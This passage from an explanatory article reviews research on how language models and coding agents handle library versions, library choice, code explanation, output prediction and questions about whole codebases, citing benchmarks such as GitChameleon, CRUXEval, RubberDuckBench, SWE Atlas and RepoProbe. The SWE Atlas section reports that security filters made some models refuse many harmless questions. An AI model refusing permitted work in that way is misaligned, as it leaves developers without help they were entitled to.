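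The overall figure also reflects the sample, in which about two thirds of the code was up to date. With equal numbers of old and new examples, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49% instead of 37%. The rate excludes most completions, because they used neither function. The other six models were small, and all seven are now old, so the influence of the surrounding code is probably a more lasting result than the percentages.

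Wang and colleagues also tried adding a comment naming the function to use. GPT-3.5 then switched to the replacement in 97% of the cases where it had chosen the deprecated function, but only 20.5% of its new lines exactly matched the original developer's. Some of the others may have been valid alternatives, but knowing a function's name isn't enough to call it correctly, particularly if the function takes many arguments.

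### Does documentation help?

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) states the library version in each prompt, then runs the answer against hidden tests with exactly that version installed. Its 328 problems come from 26 Python libraries, and each problem is based on a change that broke older code. The seaborn call in the first table comes from one of these problems, where GPT-4o mini wrote `bw=1.5` even though the prompt named version 0.13.0.

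Misra and colleagues chose versions released before most of the models' training cutoffs, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can tell apart versions it has already seen. The table shows the share of problems that models solved from the prompt alone, with retrieved documentation, and with a second attempt after seeing the error from one visible test.

| Model | Prompt alone | With documentation | After a test error |
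|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 61.3% |

Documentation helped all five models, but an error message helped them more. One reason is that the search found only about half of the relevant documents, so the models often answered without the page they needed. An error message also points to the specific mistake, whereas a page of documentation doesn't flag the model's usual way of calling the function as out of date. However, the models improved more on the visible test than on the hidden ones, so some repairs fixed only the visible case.

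Web search gave mixed results. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.7% of the problems with an ordinary search engine, and 55.3% when it could also run its code. GPT-4o solved 49.1% by answering directly, but only 24–34% as an agent that could search but not run code. The agent software may have caused part of that drop. These models are more than a year old, and current ones may handle library versions better.

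Code can pass its tests while using deprecated functions, which are due to be removed. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored the same answers twice, once accepting deprecated functions and once rejecting them. A model with an added memory component passed 74.4% of tasks when they were accepted and 45.1% when they were rejected. For a model given retrieved documentation, the difference was only 3.7 percentage points. Documentation may therefore do more to keep code current than ordinary test results suggest.

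### Preference for popular libraries and languages

When developers don't name a library, models tend to choose an old, well-known one. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. Across all the tasks, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it.

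The prompt told the models to use an external library, which may have encouraged them to use libraries they didn't need, although other wordings led to similar preferences. A reference solution is also only one way to do a task, so a different choice isn't necessarily a mistake.

The researchers then asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for several new projects. For a web server, 88% of the answers used Flask, released in 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, released in 2018. The researchers note that FastAPI was gaining GitHub stars much faster. But stars measure interest rather than quality, and Flask is a reasonable choice for a small website.

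Chatbots' choice of programming language is harder to defend. Twist and colleagues described five projects where speed or direct control of the computer matters, such as a trading platform that must react with very little delay. Python is relatively slow at this work, yet it was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors.

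When the researchers asked the models to rank languages for the same projects, the top recommendation matched the language the models used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A developer can therefore make a better choice by first asking for a comparison, then naming the chosen language or library in the request for code.

Popular libraries have plenty of examples for both the model and the developer to learn from, and they usually have active maintainers. Recommending them may also reduce hallucinations, since Spracklen and colleagues found that models that recommended fewer different packages invented fewer package names. A well-known library is a sensible default for a prototype or a routine task with no special requirements.

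Recommending a popular library is a mistake when the prompt or the project gives a reason to choose something else. The trading platform is a clear example because the prompt asked for speed. Adding NumPy to average three numbers gives the project another package to update for no benefit, though it would be harmless in a project that already uses NumPy throughout. Adding a second date library to a project that already has one is also a poor choice.

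Coding agents can see which libraries a project already uses, and they use a wider variety than chatbots do. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by agents and found imports of 3,988 different external libraries. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new package to the project, so much of this variety probably reflects choices people made earlier. When agents did add packages, they specified a version for 75% of them. In an earlier study of conversations with chatbots, only about 9% of discussions about libraries mentioned a version.

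Agents can also underuse libraries. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, gave agents established libraries and told them to write as little code of their own as possible. Their programs scored 61.5 out of 100 for simplicity, where 100 means as short and simple as an expert's program. The agents often rewrote features that the library already provided.

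### What automatic checks can catch

A developer can check a recommendation by looking up the package in its registry, compiling the code and running tests, each of which finds different errors.

| Error | Registry lookup | Compiler | Test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The package doesn't exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker has registered an invented name | Only if the listing shows warning signs | No | Rarely, and installation may already have run the attacker's code |
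| The function is missing from the installed version | No | Usually | If a test reaches the call |
| The function is deprecated but still works | No | Often, as a warning | Only if warnings count as failures |
| The function has the same name but behaves differently | No | No | If a test checks the result |
| The library is unnecessary or unsuitable | No | No | Only if a test measures the requirement, such as speed |

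Looking up a package in its registry is most useful when the check covers more than the name. A package that appeared last week, has hardly any downloads and doesn't link to its source code is suspicious, especially if a chatbot presented it as the standard choice. The date of the last release can also show that a real library is no longer actively maintained.

In languages such as Rust and C#, the compiler checks before a program runs that each function exists in the installed library version and receives the right types of arguments. Python normally makes no such check beforehand. *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes a way to give a model compiler feedback while it is still writing. Its tests include 30 Rust tasks built around libraries that had changed after the model's cutoff.

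Tests reliably catch version problems only if they run with the library versions that the finished program will use. A chatbot's code may pass its tests on a developer's laptop with the latest release of a library but fail on a company server that nobody has updated for two years. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) therefore sets up two environments for each of its tasks, one with older libraries and one with newer ones.

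None of these checks can establish that a library is a good fit. In the experiment by Orlanski and colleagues, established libraries made agents' programs considerably simpler but barely changed the share of tests they passed. Programs written without any library passed 86.4% of tests, and programs in the other setups passed between 84.1% and 86.6%.

Someone who knows the project has to decide whether simpler code is worth another dependency, whether the company can accept the library's license, and who will replace the library if its maintainers abandon it. A chatbot can help compare the options, but the prompt rarely contains the deciding facts. For example, it may not mention that the only person on the team who knew FastAPI has left.

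## Explaining a piece of code

Code explanation had the lowest success rate in the GitHub conversations, where ChatGPT helped in 11 of 26 cases. "Explain this code" is an ambiguous request. The developer may want to know what the code does, how it runs on a particular input, or why someone wrote it that way.

### Three kinds of explanation

Each kind needs different evidence. The examples below are about the corrected version of `merge_ranges`, the function that merges overlapping date ranges.

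| Question | Example | Evidence needed | Is the function alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | "What does this function return?" | The code and the definitions of any functions it calls | Yes, if it is self-contained |
| How does it run? | "What happens to January 1–10 and January 3–4?" | The code, the input, and any outside data or library versions that affect the result | Yes, if it is self-contained and the developer supplies the input |
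| Why is it like this? | "Why do January 1–5 and January 6–9 stay separate?" | Commit messages, issues, requirements or the author's memory | Rarely |

`merge_ranges` is self-contained because it uses only features built into Python, but functions in real projects often call code in other files.

Running code can show whether a chatbot is right about what the code does, but not about why the programmer wrote it that way. If a developer asks why a function keeps neighboring ranges separate, a chatbot might answer that back-to-back hotel bookings belong to different guests. That is plausible, but nothing in the function refers to hotels, and the programmer may never have thought about neighboring ranges. A better answer would explain which comparison keeps the ranges separate and add that the code doesn't show the reason for it.

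### A name that contradicts the code

Going by its name, this function should return the latest day of the month that has a booking:

```python
def latest_booking(days):
    latest = days[0]
    for day in days[1:]:
        if day < latest:
            latest = day
    return latest
```

Suppose a developer runs the code with bookings on the 5th, the 2nd and the 9th. The table compares what happens at each step with a plausible but incorrect explanation.

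| Code | What happens | Plausible wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| `latest = days[0]` | `latest` is 5 | It starts with the first booking |
| `for day in days[1:]` | `day` is 2 | It goes through the other bookings |
| `if day < latest` | 2 is less than 5, so the condition is true | It checks whether this booking is later, and the 2nd is not |
| `latest = day` | `latest` becomes 2 | It skips this line and keeps the 5th |
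| `for day in days[1:]` | `day` is 9 | It moves on to the 9th |
| `if day < latest` | 9 is not less than 2, so `latest` stays 2 | The 9th is later, so it becomes the latest booking |
| `return latest` | The function returns 2 | The function returns 9 |

The wrong explanation describes the loop's structure correctly but misreads the `<`. Running the function on these three bookings exposes the mistake, whereas a single booking would not, because the earliest and latest day would be the same. To check an explanation, a developer needs an input for which a wrong explanation would predict a result different from the actual one.

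Once the developer knows that the function returns the earliest day, they still have to read the code that calls it to find out whether the name or the comparison is wrong. If the program uses the result to decide when to start cleaning rooms, the function works but needs a better name. If it uses the result to decide when the hotel can close for the winter, `<` should be `>`.

Current models would probably notice the contradiction in a function this short. It is easier to miss in a function of several hundred lines, where the comparison is far below the name.

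### Why names and comments mislead models

A model learns from its training data that names usually match behavior. Most functions with "latest" in their names return the latest of something, so words like "most recent" become likely in the explanation. This usually helps, since good names carry information about purpose that the rest of the code lacks. It becomes a problem when the name is wrong and the model gives it more weight than the rest of the code.

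*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested how names affect models' understanding of code. It renamed functions and variables without changing what the programs did, using either neutral names such as `func0` and `var1` or names from an unrelated program. Performance generally fell as the names became less informative or more misleading, and the models' answers often shifted toward what the false names implied. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote a summary that matched the misleading names and contradicted the code. Changes to the prompt and additional training did not remove the effect. The larger models in the study, such as GPT-4o mini, are now old.

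Removing descriptive names from code affects explanations of its purpose most. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), Le, Pham and colleagues showed GPT-4o the code of a Minesweeper game. With the original names, the model recognized the game and described how a player wins. With neutral names, it described updates to a grid line by line and did not mention Minesweeper. Across a set of such programs, GPT-4o's score for summarizing whole classes (groups of related functions and data) fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7.

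These drops probably overstate how much the models misunderstood. A model judge compared each summary with a reference written for the original code, so an accurate description of grid updates would lose marks for not naming the game. GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1 on programs from coding contests, where names are short to begin with and the purpose is clear from the algorithm.

Le and colleagues also asked models to predict the output of programs, which should not depend on names. On the contest programs, four models scored an average of 90% with the original names, 87% with misleading names and 76% with names that look almost identical, such as long strings of similar characters. This suggests that models had more trouble telling variables apart than ignoring misleading names. Familiar names may also help a model recall published answers. When the researchers changed the inputs,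 Llama 4 Maverick still gave the old output for nine contest programs with the original names, but for only three with misleading names.

False comments can lower accuracy more than false names. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) inserted comments that contradicted the code and again asked models for its output. Accuracy fell by an average of 13 percentage points across the 17 models that answered directly. Models trained to reason before answering mostly lost 3 to 6 points.

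More specific false hints had a much larger effect on one of these reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini, whose score on contest programs fell from 100% to 72% at its high-effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point. In one case, another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, worked out the right output, repeatedly checked it because of the false hint, and finally wrote "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

Telling DeepSeek-V3 to ignore misleading comments in code raised its accuracy from 70% to 82% when it reasoned step by step, but only from 40% to 42% when it answered directly. Its accuracy was higher on code without those comments, at 92% with reasoning and 68% without. A developer who suspects that comments are outdated would do better to delete them from the pasted code than to tell the model to ignore them.

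### The purpose of faulty code

Familiar patterns can mislead a model even when the names carry no information. For *Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Programming Assistant* (2023), Tian, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 programs that students in Singapore had written for five assignments, 2,442 of them correct and 1,783 faulty. They asked it to say in one sentence what each program was meant to do, without details of the code.

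One student had to write a function that removes duplicates from a list. The student's function built the right list but had no `return` line, so in Python it returned `None` (no value). ChatGPT said the function returned a list of the unique elements. The researchers renamed the function `a` and got the same result, so ChatGPT must have recognized the loop that builds a list without duplicates.

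ChatGPT's explanations of faulty programs matched the assignment descriptions about as closely as its explanations of correct ones. The main exceptions were nearly empty functions, such as those with only a `return` line, which gave ChatGPT no pattern to recognize.

Repairing a program requires some idea of what it should have done. Given only the faulty code, ChatGPT produced at least one working repair in five attempts for 84% of the programs, and for 98% of those written for the assignment about duplicates. Tian and colleagues also had ChatGPT infer the purpose of each of 39 faulty programs and write tests based on it. This revealed the defects in 30 of the programs.

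The same ability is harmful when someone needs to know what the code does now. A developer investigating why a list has turned into `None` may rule out the function that contains the bug if told that it returns the unique elements. ChatGPT's answer was reasonable in the experiment because the question was what the code was intended to do. The prompt "Explain this code" leaves unclear whether the developer wants the intended or the actual behavior. Asking for both, and for any difference between them, avoids the ambiguity.

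### Predicting how code runs

Researchers often test whether a model understands code by asking it to predict an output without running anything. *CRUXEval* (2024), the best-known benchmark of this kind, has 800 short Python functions written by the open model Code Llama. In one task, the model receives a function and an input and must give the exact output. In the other, it receives a function and an output and must find any input that produces that output. A program checks each answer by running the function, so no one has to grade written explanations.

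According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning, early models that did well at writing code on HumanEval could still fail CRUXEval's basic questions about tracing code, and even GPT-4 had clear weaknesses. By 2026, the best models predicted 99% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested whether such scores hold up when the questions change. It gave the functions new inputs, renamed variables using common names from other projects, or rewrote the code without changing its behavior, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.

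| Model | Original | New inputs | New names | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 96.6% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 79.6% | 75.8% | 76.4% |

GPT-5.2's score may have dropped because it had memorized parts of the benchmark in their original form, rather than because it depends heavily on names. Its score also fell to 76% when Spiess and colleagues kept the original functions and inputs and only added instructions about types and errors to the prompt. Almost any change to the published question therefore lowered its score by about 20 points or more. The researchers used each model's default settings, so the models may also have done different amounts of reasoning.

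The wording of the prompt mattered even more for inputs that make a function crash. The standard prompt asks for an output value and doesn't mention errors. GPT-5.2 predicted the right error in 15% of these cases with that prompt, and in 81% when the prompt also included an instruction and an example about errors. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 49% to 98%. Developers who want to know how code can fail should therefore ask about failures explicitly.

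Predicting a program's output correctly doesn't prove that a model followed the program's steps. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collected 255 programs that solve 60 problems in different ways, and asked about both final outputs and values partway through the run. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 predicted the outputs of every version correctly on all test inputs for 85% of the problems. It answered only 19% of the questions about intermediate values correctly. Asking it to reason step by step raised that to 65%.

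Seven of the eight models in the study scored between 63% and 68% on intermediate values when they reasoned step by step. That range is suspiciously narrow for models of such different ability, and some of the questions, which language models wrote and people checked, may have been ambiguous. Still, *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites a similar mismatch in a 2025 study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, in which correct predictions sometimes came with flawed explanations.

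Programs that run for many steps remain difficult for the newest models. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) uses 371 programs, mostly solutions to programming contest problems, and sets a shorter and a longer task for each. In one example, a loop runs 5 times on the short input and 1,002 times on the long one. Besides predicting the output, the model has to give the values of several variables midway through the long run and after the loop ends. In the table, missing answers count as wrong.

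| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |

Reasoning makes a large difference, probably because it lets the model write down values as it goes. GPT-5.6 Sol was better at giving the final output of a long run than the values of the variables at the end of the loop. A model that recognizes the algorithm may be able to calculate the output in another way. However, the questions about variables are harder in any case, because they require several correct values in a fixed format.

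Few developers need to know a variable's exact value after 501 rounds of a loop, and those who do can print it. Li, Sun and colleagues point out in *Codoku* (2026) that predicting a program's output no longer tests a coding agent's understanding, because the agent can run the program. They instead ask agents to fill in a program's missing variables, numbers and operators so that the program follows a prescribed path and returns a given value. Five leading models, allowed to use any tools, solved 39–77% of the small puzzles, and the best solved 54% of the large ones.

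These puzzles are unlike anything a developer would ask, so they don't show how well agents explain code. Running the code helps agents answer ordinary questions about its behavior, though each run shows what happens for only one input.

### Why matching words is a poor test

Output prediction gives a clear score but doesn't test the explanation that a developer would read. For years, researchers scored code summaries by their overlap with a human-written reference. BLEU counts short word sequences that the two texts share, and METEOR also matches words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both, though not necessarily side by side. If that series has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the usual score is

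ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*).

Suppose the reference for `latest_booking` is "Returns the earliest day in the list". The false summary "Returns the latest day in the list" shares six of its seven words, so it scores 12/14, or 0.86. The correct summary "Finds the smallest value it is given" shares only "the" and scores 2/14, or 0.14. This score gives every word equal weight, even one that reverses the meaning of an explanation.

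Tian and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to compare the meaning of each explanation with that of the assignment description, which served as the reference. BERT converted each text into a list of numbers, and they measured how similar the lists were. This method can recognize a paraphrase. But a reference for faulty code has to describe the fault, and these references described the intended program, so an explanation that overlooked the missing `return` line could get a high score.

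Even a good reference answer can't cover every correct response. For example, "Yes, they differ if the key is missing" and "No, they don't differ if the key is present" can both be correct when the question is whether two operations differ. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a detailed rubric for each question.

### Questions from code reviews

Mohammed and colleagues took their questions from comments on pull requests in open-source projects. Most such comments discuss requirements or suggest small edits. In samples of 100 comments per language, only 23 for Java, 35 for C++ and 49 for Python required reasoning about how the code works. A language model selected suitable comments and rephrased them as clear questions, which people checked. The final benchmark has 15 questions, five per language, from 13 projects. They cover the behavior of project code and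 libraries, the values of variables, and performance.

In one C++ project, a reviewer asked why the author had switched from `[]` to `at` to look up a value in a map, which stores values under keys. The author explained that the map no longer changes after it is created, and that `[]` can add new entries. The benchmark question is how the two operations differ in this code.

A typical textbook answer would get at most three of the seven points, because it describes C++ correctly but misses the point here. In that answer, `at` protects this code against missing keys because it reports an error if the key is missing, while `[]` adds a new entry.

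| What the rubric requires | Points | Textbook answer |
|---|---|---|
| The two operations differ | 2 | 2 |
| They treat missing keys differently, but this code never looks up a missing key | 3 | 1 at most |
| The surrounding function is `const`, meaning that it may not change the object, so `[]` doesn't work there | 2 | 0 |

Each rubric took an average of 12 person-hours. The researchers wrote small programs to confirm the right answers, then revised the rubrics using a sample of model responses. False statements lost more points than omissions. Three people graded every response and agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.991. A model judge was less reliable (0.709), and some of its scores were off by more than 20%.

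The 20 models scored 60% on average. Grok 4 came first with 69.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4 with 68.5% and GPT-5 with 67.8%, but the differences among the top 13 models were not statistically significant. Most points came from partly correct answers. No model got full marks in all three attempts on more than two of the 15 questions.

On average, models made false claims in response to 58.3% of the questions. The rate was 40% for Grok 4 and 67% for o3, even though o3 was among the five best models overall. Some models with low rates, such as Llama 3.3, lost most of their points for leaving things out. A short answer contains fewer claims that could be false, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean the model understood more.

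Models did better on questions about library behavior (63.7%) than on questions about the project's own code (55.0%), as expected if they rely on general knowledge from training. But there were so few questions that one unusually hard one could account for much of the difference. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may make fewer false claims.

### Do explanations help people understand code?

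An accurate explanation can still be unhelpful. For example, a line-by-line description of `latest_booking` could be correct but not mention that the name is wrong. None of these benchmarks measures whether people understand code better after reading a model's answer. A controlled experiment would test this by giving developers the same unfamiliar code, with or without an explanation, and asking them to predict its output on a new input or change it without further help.

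Misleading names can also fool people. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which descriptive names helped programmers find faults faster, while misleading versions of familiar code features led them to a false first interpretation. If a chatbot relies on the same misleading name in its explanation, it will confirm the reader's first impression and give them less reason to check the code.

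## Answering questions about a whole codebase

Answering questions about a real project often requires evidence from several files, and sometimes from the running program. A chatbot that sees only one pasted function lacks this evidence, so researchers mostly give these questions to coding agents. Recent agents find many of the relevant facts, but their answers are often incomplete.

### From question to answer

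Suppose the project with `merge_ranges` and `price_list` belongs to a hotel, and a developer asks, "Why does a guest who books January 1–5 and then January 6–9 get two lines on the invoice?" The table shows how an agent could work out the answer.

| Step | In this example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | The developer wants to know the cause, and perhaps whether it is deliberate | The agent starts redesigning the invoice |
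| Find the relevant files | A search for "invoice" leads to the code that prints the lines | The agent reads an old template that the program no longer uses |
| Follow the calls | The invoice code calls `price_list`, which calls `merge_ranges` | The agent stops at `price_list` and blames the prices |
| Run the program | Bookings that share a day produce one line, and neighboring bookings produce two | The agent assumes this without trying it |
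| Write the answer | The answer names the comparison in `merge_ranges` and quotes the output of both runs | The answer says only that the system "handles bookings separately" |

An agent can struggle to find the right file if the question and the code use different words. For example, if a question about invoices depends on the function `merge_ranges`, which never mentions the word "invoice", the agent can find the function only by following the calls to it.

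Even then, neither the code nor the two runs show whether the hotel wanted neighboring bookings to stay separate.

### SWE Atlas Codebase QnA

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a group of benchmarks for coding agents. One of them, Codebase QnA, has 124 questions about 11 open-source projects in Go, Python, C and TypeScript. Professional engineers studied each project and wrote questions that require an agent to run the software as well as read its code. About 35% of the questions concern a system's design, 30% ask for the cause of puzzling behavior, and 23% are questions a new team member might ask. The rest cover security and the use of libraries.

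One question is about k6, a program that tests how websites perform under heavy traffic. A developer notices that k6 reports a connection time for the first request to a site but exactly zero for later ones. The developer lists several other oddities and suspects that the measuring code is broken. According to the rubric, all the oddities have harmless explanations. For instance, the later connection times are zero because k6 reuses the open connection, and some readings on Windows are zero because of limits in the system's timer. An agent that tried to repair the measuring code would fail, because the benchmark gives no credit if the agent has changed the project.

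The rubrics average 12.3 items per question according to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard, but 10.5 according to the paper by Raghavendra and colleagues. Three experts reviewed the items, and the team dropped any that at least two experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Claude Opus 4.5 judges whether an answer meets each remaining item, and the answer counts as correct only if it meets all of them.

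Scores have risen quickly. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* leaderboard with 31.5%. In May, Raghavendra and colleagues reported 40.8% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 later led an undated version of the leaderboard with 45.4%. By October, Claude Opus 5 had reached 63.2%. The table shows some of the October results.

| Model | Complete answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0% |
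| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% |

The October list predates Claude Fable 5.2. The list's margins of error are about five points, so the top four models are too close to rank with confidence. Even these margins are probably too narrow, because they seem to be calculated as if three attempts at one question were attempts at three different questions.

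Refusals also affect the ranking. Security filters made Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse an unusually large number of harmless questions. Scale Labs scored these refusals as zero, reasoning that users would be refused too. Fable 5's 39.0% therefore reflects how useful it was with its filters on, and probably understates how well it could read code. The leaderboard marks Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra with the same asterisk as these two models, so refusals may have lowered their scores as well.

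### The effect of requiring every item

An answer that meets each of *n* independent items with probability *p* meets all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. With 12 items, a model that meets each one 90% of the time would give complete answers to 28% of the questions. At 96%, it would give complete answers to 61%.

By the same formula, the rise from 31.5% to 63.2% corresponds to the share of items met rising from about 91% to 96%. The best agents went from missing about one item in 11 to about one in 27. That is a large improvement, but a developer reading the answers might not feel that the newer agent was twice as good.

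In practice, an agent that never finds the right file will probably miss several items at once, so the items are not independent. When the misses are concentrated in a few bad answers, more of the other answers are complete, so an agent could score 63% while meeting fewer than 96% of the items. The 96% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

Requiring answers to meet every item also magnifies grading mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of the items that answers met, an answer that met all 12 of its items would fail 11% of the time. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers five times, and its verdict was the same every time on 99.2% of the items. Across 200 verdicts, it also agreed closely with human graders (a kappa of 0.88), though it could still have wrongly rejected some items.

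A rubric can even require something that the developer didn't explicitly ask for. One question is about how alerts behave when Grafana, a program for monitoring other systems, is overloaded. The developer asks what the program works on next, what happens to canceled checks, whether results arrive out of order, how a normal run differs, and whether any messages or timing patterns stand out. The developer never mentions retries, but the last of the 11 rubric items requires the answer to report how Grafana retries a failed check. An agent that answers every explicit part but leaves this out could get no credit.

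### Evidence from running the program

In another SWE Atlas question, a developer wants to know why SimpleLogin, an email forwarding service, sometimes sends a reply to the wrong user. The answer has to show three things:

- The database allows two contacts to have the same reply address, and the program uses whichever it finds first.
- In a series of test replies, the same address leads to different contacts and eventually to a different user.
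- A reply that matches no contact bounces in a particular way.

GPT-5.4 set up a database, created two contacts with the same reply address and sent four test replies. It then deleted one contact and showed that the next reply went to another user. It failed because it never tried an address without a contact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the cause in the code but tested only one reply, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran no test that reproduced the problem. All three scored zero, although GPT-5.4's answer would probably have been enough for a developer trying to fix the misdirected mail.

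These differences were typical of the models. Raghavendra and colleagues had a language model classify why the best agents missed rubric items. GPT models mostly missed them because they left out information. The most common reason for Claude models, at 46%, was that their answers lacked evidence from running the program. Claude models often explained the code when the question asked what happened in a live run.

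Scale AI also tested agents that could search and open files but not run commands. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 29.0% to 16.1%, and a GPT-5.2 model's score fell from 29.0% to 17.7%. A large drop was to be expected, since Scale AI designed the questions to require running the software. Surprisingly, the agents still answered about one question in six completely, apparently by working out from the code what running it would show.

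The software around the model has a smaller effect. GPT-5.4 scored 40.8% in OpenAI's agent, Codex, and 36.3% in a minimal agent that offers only a command line. Across SWE Atlas, which also covers writing tests and restructuring code, models made 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls in their makers' agents as in the minimal one.

Longer answers tended to score better, perhaps because each extra paragraph is another chance to satisfy an item. But the experts' own answers, which satisfy every item, were shorter than the average answer from any model that Scale AI tested in March.

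### Questions from GitHub Discussions

The SWE Atlas questions are demanding and rather long. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that people asked in GitHub Discussions, a forum attached to a project. Unlike many bug reports, these questions usually don't include an error message or file name that an agent could use to find the relevant code. The benchmark has 500 questions from 50 projects that started in 2024 or later, and each question has an answer that someone in the discussion accepted. The projects average about 380,000 lines of code.

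Each answer can earn up to ten points. Nine are divided among one to four facts from the accepted answer, some of which allow partial credit, and the tenth is for clarity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the grading checklists, which people then inspected, and it also graded the answers. All 20 models worked inside the same agent, Claude Code. The table shows the results for six of them.

| Model | All points | Points for facts | Clarity point | Full marks |
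|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 60.3% | 84.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.1% | 60.2% | 79.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 57.6% | 85.6% | 24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.2% | 58.3% | 78.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 53.6% | 71.6% | 21.8% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 52.9% | 72.2% | 21.3% |

GPT-5.2 had the best overall score of the 20 models, slightly ahead of the newer GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 earned full marks most often. The 20 models did not include any from the top of the October SWE Atlas leaderboard, so current agents would probably score higher.

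All the models scored higher on clarity than on facts. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because an answer loses the clarity point only if it is badly organized or contains severe hallucinations, while it can lose points for facts by leaving out a detail. Still, readers can't assume that an answer includes all the facts because it is easy to follow.

Full marks were rare even though each checklist has at most five items, including clarity. One likely reason is that the facts on each checklist come from one person's forum reply. If a maintainer mentioned two possible solutions, an agent that explains only one loses points, even if that solution works. The full-marks rate therefore partly measures how often an agent's answer includes the same information as the maintainer's.

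### Edit bias

Yang and colleagues use the term "edit bias" for proposing code changes when the question called for an explanation of existing code. Their main example comes from adk-python, a toolkit for building AI agents. A Windows user asked whether it was possible to add a setting for where the program saves its logs, because the program failed with a privilege error when creating a symlink (a special file that points to another file).

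GPT-5.2 said yes and explained in detail how to add a `log_dir` setting. The setting would have moved the logs to another folder, but the program would still have tried to create a symlink and crashed. The maintainer explained that creating the symlink required a special privilege in any folder. Replacing `os.symlink` with `shutil.copy2`, which copies the file instead, let the logs work without that privilege. GPT-5.2 scored 0 out of 4 on the items about the cause and its solution.

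This example is less clear-cut than the term suggests, because the maintainer's solution is also a code change and the user did ask for a new setting. GPT-5.2's mistake was designing a change before working out why the program crashed. A developer can make this less likely by giving the error message and asking for its cause before discussing any solution.

To see how common edit bias is, Yang and colleagues took the answers from three models that scored below 60% and had Gemini 3 Flash sort them into five types of failure. They manually checked the answers it labeled as edit bias.

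| Type of failure | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the code but misinterpreted it | 29.2% | 43.0% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| Gave a vague or incomplete explanation | 38.5% | 21.0% | 25.0% | 28.2% |
| Missed relevant files | 17.7% | 21.0% | 18.0% | 18.9% |
| Edit bias | 10.4% | 13.0% | 24.0% | 15.8% |
| Invented something that doesn't exist | 3.1% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 3.7% |

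These are shares of the low-scoring answers only. The types also overlap, since an agent that proposes the wrong change has usually misunderstood the problem too.

Invented files, functions and settings caused only 3.7% of the failures on average. An agent can open the project's files, so it has less need to guess names than a chatbot recommending a package from memory. Much more often, agents found the right code but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Following the code in the cited lines, or running it, could therefore catch many more mistakes than checking that every function in an answer exists.

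### Remembering a project or reading it

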